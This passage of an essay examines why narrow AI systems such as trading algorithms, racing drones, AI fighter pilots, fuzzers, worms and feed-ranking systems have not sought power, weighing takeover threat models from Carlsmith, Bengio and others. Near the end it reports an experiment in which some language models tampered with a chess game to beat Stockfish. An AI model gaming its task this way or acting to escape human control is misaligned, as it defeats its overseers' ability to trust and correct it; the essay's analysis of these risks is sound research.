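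An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares, and some orders were matched with offers that nobody had expected to be used, at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

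The cause of the crash remains disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. If the prosecutors were right, the crash combined an accident with deliberate manipulation by a person. Neither explanation involves an algorithm that aimed to bring the market down.

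Knight Capital's failure had a simpler cause. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm started using new software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades.

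According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the server sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Staff first removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made things worse because the old function then ran on those too. By the time they stopped it, Knight held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. It lost more than $460 million, needed a $400 million rescue from investors, and paid a $12 million penalty for lacking adequate controls.

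The program had no model of what the firm wanted, so it could neither notice the mistake nor resist being corrected. An engineer with such a model would have stopped after the first few seconds.

### Learning to keep prices high

Engineers wrote the rules that failed in 2010 and 2012, but programs that learn can also find harmful strategies that nobody wrote. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary price-setting, not finance. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that sold similar products and set their prices with separate programs, each using a simple learning method called Q-learning.

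In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, and its only information was the pair of prices from the period before. It kept a table with an estimated value for each possible price in each situation, 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries in all. After each period it updated a single entry:

new Q = (1 − α)Q + α(π + δM)

Here Q is the entry's old value, π is the profit the firm has just made, and M is the highest value in the table for the new situation. The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets the weight of future profits. If the old value is 10, the profit is 1, M is 12, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new value is 10.36. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to those with the highest values.

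Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 such sessions for each setting. They measured the outcome as

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π̄ is the average profit after learning, π_N is the profit under normal competition, and π_M is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopolist. Two programs reached 85 per cent of the way from competition to monopoly. Three reached 64 per cent and four reached 56 per cent. They had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

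Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The original cut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. The programs also priced almost competitively when they had no memory of past prices. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a human cartel do.

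Dou and colleagues moved the experiment to a financial market. Two Q-learning speculators were given an asset's true value and chose how much of it to trade. Other simulated traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker set the price. Heavy trading by either speculator moves the price towards the true value and leaves less profit for both, so trading less is the equivalent of charging a high price in a shop.

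When there was little random trading, the two trading programs learned to trade less aggressively and got about 75 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. This raised their profits by only about 10 per cent. They also appeared to punish deviations. They did not react when the price moved slightly more than expected, but after larger moves both traded aggressively for about two periods. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

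When there was a lot of random trading, the speculators were restrained for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If an aggressive trade was unlucky and made a large loss, the program gave that strategy a low value and rarely tried it again. If the trade was lucky, the program overvalued the strategy but kept using it until experience corrected the estimate. The lasting errors were therefore those that undervalued aggressive trading. Because both speculators made this mistake, both profited from it. In either case the market became less liquid, meaning that trades moved prices more, and prices became a poorer guide to the asset's value.

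Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion is a secret agreement and that these programs have no agreement or intent. That is a good objection to calling the programs guilty of something, but other traders pay the same price whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

A more damaging objection is that the apparent punishments are closer to a shared habit than to a strategy for disciplining a rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the pricing experiment and tested the finished programs with learning switched off. The high prices were robust, but the programs deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose. Better-chosen cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them.

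The habit also depends on the partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate runs, coordination fell by 80 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop, from 85 to about 20 per cent, although their programs recovered most of the loss once they adapted to each other. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews other work in which high prices break down against new opponents, which are common in real markets.

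They also leave little time to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that the million or so periods in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would take dozens of years if prices changed every hour. The speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which is about six hours to a year and a half of uninterrupted trading at one period per millisecond. Faster methods weaken this objection. *Convergence to collusion* also found that some of them reached high prices much sooner in a subset of runs, and *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites experiments in which programs trained beforehand did so too.

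Whichever side is right about the punishments, Q-learning involves little planning, because the program looks up the best entry in a table and has no model for predicting a rival's reply. At the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, however, Goldstein (2026), one of Dou's co-authors, presented simulations in which speculators using newer algorithms learned to coordinate whole price paths. They bought aggressively together until a bubble formed, then sold together and caused a crash.

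### What regulators worry about

Competition law is poorly suited to collusion between algorithms because it mostly relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, and programs that learn separately leave no messages to find. Calvano and colleagues see one advantage for regulators, who could obtain a suspect algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager.

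Central banks have been more concerned with financial stability. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once. It also warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without its managers intending this. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI in finance.

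The concern about similar models is plausible. Market prices can be reasonable even when many traders are wrong, if their mistakes are independent and cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that this may fail when traders use the same model or similar training data, because they may all be wrong in the same direction. Goldstein told the ECB forum that human traders may still have an advantage over AI in many cases, which would limit the damage, but that result comes from early theoretical work.

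### Money without strategic awareness

A trading algorithm that causes market stress for profit, a possibility the Bank of England has raised, comes closer to power-seeking than anything a chess engine could do. Unlike a chess engine's moves, a trading algorithm's orders affect real people, and training can reward orders that harm them.

Trading algorithms are rewarded through prices. Goldstein's speculators learned that certain sequences of trades were followed by profitable prices, but their inputs didn't show whether the other traders were people or random number generators. A profitable algorithm often gets more capital, but only because managers decide to provide it, and its data include nothing about those managers. It can control a billion dollars without representing anything the money could buy except securities.

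Trading algorithms can take real actions in a domain that grants power, and some of them plan. But they lack strategic awareness because their world models cover little more than prices, orders and inventory. This reasoning does not apply to trading systems built on large language models, which can represent owners, regulators and off switches.

The documented danger of the narrow algorithms is accidents, which can be severe. Knight's program nearly destroyed the firm in less than an hour. But a five-second pause was enough to interrupt the crash of 2010, and Knight's program stayed off once staff found and disabled the right code. Neither system acted to evade the people who stopped it.

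## Narrow systems in warfare, hacking and persuasion

Hacking, persuasion and military strategy are all on Carlsmith's list of tasks that grant power. If narrow systems were safe only because most of them work in unimportant fields, those in these three fields should be takeover risks. Some of them outperform any person at their task, and they also act on the real world by flying fighter jets, spreading through computer networks, or deciding which posts billions of people see first.

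### A racing drone trained in simulation

Small drones like those used in racing now carry explosives in the war in Ukraine, so a program that flies them better than the best human pilots has a military use. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, the first program to win drone races against human champions.

Swift locates the drone by estimating its movement from a camera and motion sensors, finding the corners of the racing gates in the camera image, and comparing those corners with a map of the track. A small neural network then flies the drone. Its input is 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for the previous command. Its output is four numbers, which set the total thrust and the rate of rotation around three axes.

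The network learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. At each step it earned a reward of

r = λ(d₁ − d₂) + v + s − c

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the next gate before and after the step, and λ sets the weight given to progress. The term v rewards keeping the gate in the camera's view, s rewards smooth commands, and c is a penalty of 5 for a crash. Each practice flight had a limited number of steps, so a faster drone passed more gates and collected more reward. A hundred simulated drones practised at once, and the initial training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

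A simulator never models air resistance or blurred camera images exactly. The researchers therefore flew the real drone around the track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded its true position. They measured the errors in Swift's position estimates and in the simulator's predictions of the drone's acceleration. They then added models of both errors to the simulator and continued training in it. Without such data, none of three rival methods completed a lap in simulated tests with realistic errors.

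Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. That is 15 wins in 25 races, but a racer no better than its opponents would do at least that well about a fifth of the time by luck. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's, which is better evidence of its speed.

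Swift did not perceive its opponents. It flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. Four of its ten losses involved a collision with the other drone.

### Races since 2025

Swift raced on a track where its developers could collect precise data. The organisers of an Abu Dhabi competition in April 2025 allowed no external tracking and gave every team's drone a single camera. Researchers at Delft University of Technology describe their winning drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). Its control network has only three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. To prepare it for differences between simulation and reality, the team randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties during training, in many cases by 40 or 50 per cent.

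MonoRace, an autonomous racing drone, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international drone race. MonoRace's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the best time by any of the champions in the knockout rounds was 19.71 seconds. But none of them recorded a time when racing against MonoRace, and MonoRace didn't record one in the final either. It also came third in a race between four autonomous drones, because it had no way of avoiding the other drones.

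Humans regained the title in January 2026. Minchan Kim, a South Korean pilot, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, said that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby drone could also make it lose control. The best racing programs are therefore faster than the best people but do not reliably beat them, and a battlefield would presumably disturb the programs more than a racing hall does.

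### AI pilots in fighter jets

In air combat, a program also has to track an opponent. In August 2020 the American military research agency DARPA held a contest of simulated dogfights (close-range fights) between F-16 jets. A program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat seven other programs and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

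The conditions favoured the program. Aviation Today (2020) notes that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* adds that the jets could use only their guns, and that the program could ignore safety rules the pilot followed by habit, such as staying at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. The pilot never hit the program's jet, but he survived longer in each round as he learned how it flew.

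The US Air Force then put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, and the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during these fights. Officials declined to say who won, according to DailyAI's *DARPA tested an AI-piloted F-16 jet in human vs AI dogfight*. The simulated contest therefore remains the main public evidence that such programs outfly people.

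In April 2026, an AI agent used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, a T-38. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. DARPA (2026) announced that by July, AI was also flying standard F-16s fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control.

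| System | What it perceives | What it controls | Who chooses its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Its own motion and the next gate | Thrust and rotation of a small drone | The researchers, who gave it a map of the gates |
| MonoRace | Images from one camera, and its own motion | The drone's motors | The race organisers, who placed the gates |
| Heron's dogfighting program | The exact state of both simulated jets | A simulated F-16 and its gun | The contest organisers, who gave it one opponent |
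| X-62A agent, April 2026 | Infrared data about another aircraft | The flight of a real jet | The test team, which supplied the T-38 |

Some weapons select individual targets without an operator approving each one. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto any radar whose signal matches one it has stored. People still choose the area and the types of radar, and the Harpy has no representation of the wider war.

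Carlsmith's list names military strategy, but these systems only fly and aim. The officer in charge of the dogfighting contest described a similar division of labour, with AI handling tactical tasks while the pilot concentrates on strategy and supervises several aircraft. The Air Force plans a fleet of more than 1,000 unpiloted warplanes, according to Strauss (2024), and officials have promised human oversight whenever weapons are involved. Such a fleet would make the Air Force more powerful, but it would also make errors more dangerous. Anyone who gained control of it could misuse it too, though neither danger requires an aircraft with goals of its own.

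### Fuzzers

In hacking, the oldest superhuman tool is the fuzzer, which looks for flaws in a program by running it on damaged input. To test an image viewer, for example, it starts with a few ordinary image files. It flips some bits, deletes or repeats a section, runs the viewer on the altered file, and records any crash. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Barton Miller and his students tried a crude version that sent random characters to standard Unix programs and made at least a quarter of them crash or hang.

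Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program's code each file reaches. If an altered file reaches code that no earlier file did, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't start with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all four at once takes about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average. But if the program checks one byte at a time, a file reaches new code with each correct byte. The fuzzer then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, provided it alters the right byte each time.

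This simple feedback can produce results that look like understanding. In 2014 Michał Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, had it test a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a file containing only the word "hello". After about six hours AFL had constructed a valid JPEG, although the fuzzer contained no information about what an image is.

Google reported in 2017 that OSS-Fuzz, its free service for testing open-source software, was processing 10 trillion inputs a day. A person trying one input per second would need more than 300,000 years to match one day's total. By May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

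Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The fuzzer produces a file that crashes the program and a record of where it failed, which can help a developer repair the program or a criminal attack it. An attacker would still have to establish that the flaw can be exploited, develop a way to exploit it, find a computer that runs the faulty version, and have a reason to break into it. The fuzzer does none of this. It searches for inputs that reach new code in one program, and it treats a crash in hospital software the same as a crash in a video game.

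Specialised software can automate more of these steps. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, seven systems found flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploited them against one another and repaired their own copies, all without human help. The winner, Mayhem, arguably planned, since it assessed the drawbacks of a repair before making it, but it did so only within the contest, on computers that the organisers had isolated from the internet. It later finished last in a competition against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. General models can now find and exploit flaws, and they contain far more knowledge about the world than Mayhem did.

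### Self-copying malware

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Unlike a fuzzer, it breaks into real computers, and its copies run on other people's hardware, which can look from outside like an AI system acquiring computing power. In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that computer viruses are more like the systems he worries about than nuclear contamination is, since people design viruses to spread. But he says that viruses also lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

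The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how little a program needs in order to spread. It was 376 bytes long, shorter than this paragraph. It sent copies of itself to random internet addresses, with no list of targets and no record of where it had been. Any server that received a copy and had a particular unrepaired flaw began doing the same. In the first minutes, the number of infected servers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes.

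| Worm | How far it spread | How the outbreak ended |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | Programmers at several universities took it apart and shared repairs within days |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes | Network operators blocked its traffic, and owners restarted and updated their servers |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of computers | Defenders took over the web addresses it used for instructions, but many infections remained |
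| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | A researcher registered a web address that made new copies stop when they could reach it |

Slammer's growth soon slowed because its own traffic clogged the networks it was using. A program trying to keep control of those servers would have had reason to spread more quietly. Slammer could not adjust, because it had no model of the network or of the people trying to stop it. WannaCry could not protect itself either. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who registered the address, did not know at first that this would stop the worm.

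Conficker is a harder case because it did resist removal. It blocked infected computers from reaching security companies' websites and checked 250 web addresses a day for new instructions. When defenders began registering those addresses in advance, a new version appeared that generated 50,000 a day. Carlsmith treats power-seeking separately from ordinary damage because of this kind of adaptive opposition. But the adaptation came from Conficker's human authors, who studied the defence and wrote the new version, and the worm stopped changing once they abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million computers were still infected six years after defenders had cut it off. The infections lasted because the owners hadn't cleaned their machines.

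Computer worms don't always benefit the people who release them. Robert Morris, the student who wrote the 1988 worm, lost control of it almost at once because it copied itself far more often than he had intended, and he was later convicted of a crime. A program can escape its author's control and do great damage without gaining any power it could use.

### How a social media feed ranks posts

A social media feed influences people by choosing what they see. Whenever someone opens the app, the ranking system gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely that person is to like each one, share it, reply to it and so on. It learned to make these predictions from the past behaviour of millions of users. It then combines them into a score

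S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

in which each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is a weight that the company chooses. The posts with the highest scores generally appear first.

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published some of the weights it used to rank posts. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 and a report to moderators −369. Suppose post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a repost and 1 per cent of a reply. Post B, which is more provocative, has a 4 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a repost and 4 per cent of a reply.

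- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.205
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.570

Post B ranks well ahead because it starts arguments. If the system also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report B, B's score falls by 0.369, to 0.201, just below A's. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, which people set.

A feed-ranking system can rank posts individually for billions of readers, which no human editor could do. Unlike the drones and worms, it also models people, but it predicts only how a user will react to a post. It doesn't predict what the company could do with the user's attention, or what would happen if an engineer changed its weights.

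### Experiments on feeds

The largest public experiments on social media feeds took place around the 2020 American presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta and recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, they gave randomly chosen users in each group a feed that showed the newest posts first.

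The ranking algorithms were clearly good at holding attention. Facebook users who kept the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platform than the average American user, while those given the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. Both figures are high because the volunteers were unusually active. The chronological feed also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw fewer uncivil ones. It made no significant difference to political polarisation, knowledge or other main attitudes.

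Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran a companion experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and they too found no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

Three months with a different feed changed few minds during an election that people were also hearing about from other sources, but these results don't measure how years of ranking had already affected people's views. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also noted that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the "normal" feed was not the usual one.

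Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports an experiment that did not need the platform's cooperation. Its 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

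*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking on nearly 5,000 American users for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. This may also explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect on Facebook.

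Feed ranking can therefore shift opinions, but the measured effects are modest, far short of superhuman persuasion. A system trained for long-term engagement might do more. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) showed in simulations that such a system can learn to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. This would be manipulation no engineer had asked for, but the system would still be optimizing for engagement, which doesn't require it to represent political power.

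### Who has gained power so far

Most of the power these systems produce has gone to the people and organisations that run them. Feed ranking helps Meta sell advertising, which brought in about $160 billion in 2024. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of owner Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of them attracted less attention than the US president's. The ranking system applies whatever weights its operators give it, whether the feed promotes its owner, calms people during an election or stirs up anger.

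The choice of domain can't explain why narrow systems have not tried to take power, since these systems work in domains that grant power and many can act without anyone approving each action. But the test is imperfect because each system, like AlphaFold, does only part of its field's work. These systems fly jets, find software crashes and sort posts, but they don't plan military strategy, carry out hacks or compose arguments. A defender of Carlsmith's capability condition could therefore say that none of them fully meets it.

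Carlsmith warns that specialised systems can still be very dangerous once they also plan with strategic awareness. Skill at hacking alone could meet his capability condition. Suppose a program is superhuman only at hacking but understands that its operators can switch it off and that copies on other computers would survive. It could spread as Slammer did while changing its methods in response to the defenders, as Conficker's creators did for their worm. It would not have to be good at persuasion or war to be hard to stop, and it could steal money to pay for skills it lacked.

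The record of drones, fuzzers, worms and feeds is not evidence against this warning, because none of them combined its skill with that kind of understanding. A program that did would need broad knowledge of people, companies and computer networks, even if it outperformed humans only at hacking.

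## Which missing property explains the difference

These narrow systems work in very different fields, and none of them has tried to take power from people. The table compares them on the four questions from the first section. "In part" means the system does only a small part of the work that brings power in its field.

| System | Does its field grant power? | Does it plan? | What its world model covers | What it can do |
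|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go engines | Hardly | Yes | The game | Choose moves |
| Pluribus (poker) | A little, through winnings | Yes | Cards, bets and chips | Place bets |
| AlphaStar and OpenAI Five | Hardly | Unclear | The game | Act in the game |
| Cicero (Diplomacy) | Hardly | Yes | The map and the players' likely moves | Move pieces and send messages to people |
| AlphaFold | In part | No | Molecules | Return a predicted structure |
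| Protein design programs | In part | Some do, arguably | Molecules | Propose sequences |
| Trading algorithms | Yes | Some do | Prices, orders and inventory | Trade real money without approval |
| Racing drones and AI pilots | In part | Unclear | Their own motion and nearby objects | Fly real aircraft |
| Fuzzers | In part | No | Which inputs reach new code | Run a program on altered input |
| Computer worms | In part | No | Almost nothing | Copy themselves to other people's computers |
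| Feed ranking | In part | Hardly | Users' reactions to posts | Choose what billions of people see |

### What the comparison rules out

No AI system has taken power from people, so we can't fully apply John Stuart Mill's method of difference to find the property that matters. The method compares two cases that match in every circumstance but one. If only one case has the outcome, that circumstance is probably part of the cause. We can still infer that a property isn't enough on its own if a system has it and shows no sign of seeking power.

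Chess engines have combined superhuman skill with planning for years, so those two properties together aren't enough to pose a takeover risk. Means of action aren't enough on their own either, since the Slammer worm spread across the internet but did nothing to keep control of the servers it reached. Trading algorithms are the most informative case, because the property they most clearly lack is a world model that extends beyond the market.

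Carlsmith requires all three of his conditions, because a system that lacked any one of them would either have no reason to seek power or probably fail to get it. The table best supports strategic awareness as the missing one, because every entry in the world-model column is narrow. But these systems may instead be harmless because none of them outperforms the best humans at a whole job that grants power. Both explanations fit the table about equally well, so choosing between them takes other evidence.

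### General knowledge and agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) favour general knowledge as the missing property. They write that narrow systems, such as chess programs, predictors of protein structure, and programs that detect cancer in medical images, are "unlikely to have the kind of general knowledge" needed to escape human control.

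The argument for this view is that escaping control would take many different kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a superintelligent system first gathers resources and skills, then gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers people. Each stage requires knowledge from several fields. A program that could break into any computer would still need to know which computers its operators don't check, how to pay for more computers, and what would make someone suspicious.

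Bengio and colleagues also explain why the most advanced AI systems are not narrow. Learning systems benefit greatly from training on many subjects, because what they learn about one helps them reason about another. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build general models even if they only want better performance, and that breadth also gives the models the knowledge they would need to escape.

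Bengio and colleagues claim that loss of control requires a system with affordances (their word for means of action), goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes knowledge. Removing any one of these, they argue, would prevent most forms of it. The danger therefore behaves more like a product of the three properties than a sum. If each property is scored from 0 to 1, a system that scores 1 for affordances, 1 for goal-directedness and 0.01 for intelligence has a product of only 0.01. These numbers are only an illustration, since Bengio and colleagues treat the properties as matters of degree and don't measure them.

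Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary image classifier isn't, because its training only fits it to the data. If its makers gave one class of image twice as much weight as another, it would have a preference. A language model that has only learned to predict human text also has no goal in this sense, though later training usually gives it goals, and a user can supply one in a prompt.

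Bengio and colleagues conclude that the safest AI is one that isn't an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. A lack of goals can't be the general reason narrow systems are safe, because chess engines have goals and are safe anyway. A narrow agent is safe as long as its knowledge stays narrow. The proposal is compatible with this, since a system without goals might stay safe even if it knew a great deal. AlphaFold has neither goals nor broad knowledge, so its record doesn't show which absence makes it safe.

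A lack of goals is also weaker protection than it seems. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. This would work with a system that knew a lot about the world, but not with Stockfish, which can only choose chess moves.

They see two ways in which narrow agents could become dangerous. Several agents with complementary skills might collude, or one might create more capable versions of itself. Their warning concerns agents that try to preserve themselves, which none of the systems in the table does.

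### Autonomy, generality and effects on the world

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems with one or two of these properties, with stricter rules for systems that have more of them. Under this scheme, AlphaFold has intelligence but not autonomy or generality.

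The scheme is attractive because people have a way to stay in control of any system that lacks one of the properties. A system without autonomy waits for instructions. A system without generality can't continue once a plan requires something outside its field, and people can outwit a system that has little intelligence.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a more detailed scheme, a version of which Nature published in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). They grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy means effect on the world, and it combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. For any agent that can act at all, their grid is equivalent to

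E = c + s − 1

Here c is 1 for a constrained effect, 2 for an intermediate one and 3 for a comprehensive one, while s is 1 for a simulated setting, 2 for one where the agent affects the world only through people, and 3 for the physical world. AlphaGo has a constrained effect in a simulated setting, so its efficacy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A self-driving car has an intermediate effect in the physical world, so its efficacy is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

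| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

AlphaGo gets an intermediate grade for autonomy because it plays without help but people start and end its games. Its other grades are all low, so there are at least three possible reasons why it is harmless, and its grades alone aren't enough to choose among them.

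Waymo's car is a better test because it falls behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on generality. It scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, and the same on goal complexity. People who worry about AI takeover tend to worry about Claude's successors rather than self-driving taxis. If they are right, generality, or something that usually comes with it, must account for much of the danger. But people's fears are weaker evidence than the behavior of AI systems. The car also fails Carlsmith's capability condition, since driving well brings little power.

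Generality is only a rough substitute for strategic awareness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by the range of tasks an agent can do, and an agent could do many tasks without any information about the people who run it. A narrow system, such as a hacking program, could also have information about who could switch it off.

Autonomy explains the least, because people can change it without changing anything else about a system. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operating the agent, collaborating with it, advising it, approving its actions, or only observing it. A trading firm could require a person to approve every order or let the same algorithm trade alone. Firms have let algorithms trade alone for years, and those algorithms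 have not started to seek power.

### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They argue that a system can become much more capable without becoming more powerful, because people decide where to use it and what it may do. If they are right, narrow systems may be harmless mainly because people have limited their power.

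The history of narrow systems fits this view well. Medallion's algorithms made Jim Simons rich, and AlphaFold brought its creators a Nobel Prize, but neither program gained anything. This view is also encouraging because it suggests that people could keep control of much more capable systems by limiting what those systems can do.

But people have already given some narrow systems considerable power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Feed-ranking systems choose what billions of people see, and a Harpy drone can destroy a radar station without a human approving the strike. Neither has used that power to gain more, so something other than a lack of power must be preventing this.

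The distinction between capability and power also holds less well for some skills than for others. AlphaFold cannot gain access to anything new by predicting a protein's shape. But a system that is good at hacking can gain access that nobody granted, and a persuasive one can talk people into granting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit from AI too, which may keep such skills in check. Even so, their explanation is stronger for AlphaFold than it would be for a superhuman hacker.

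### Language models that tampered with a chess game

An experiment from early 2025 allows a rare comparison of narrow engines and general models at the same task. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, told seven language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, which none of them could do by playing normally. According to Fortune (2025), the models always played Black and could enter commands on the computer that ran the game. They could also write out their reasoning in a space that the researchers could read. TIME reports that the team ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February.

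Palisade Research expected that models trained by trial and error to solve hard problems would be more likely than earlier ones to pursue a goal relentlessly, bypassing obstacles in ways people wouldn't want. Two of the seven models it tested tampered with their chess game without any hint from the researchers.

| Model | Trials in which it tried to tamper without a hint | Trials in which it succeeded |
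|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% | 6% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% | None |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | None | None |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | None | None |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | None, though they tried after hints | None |

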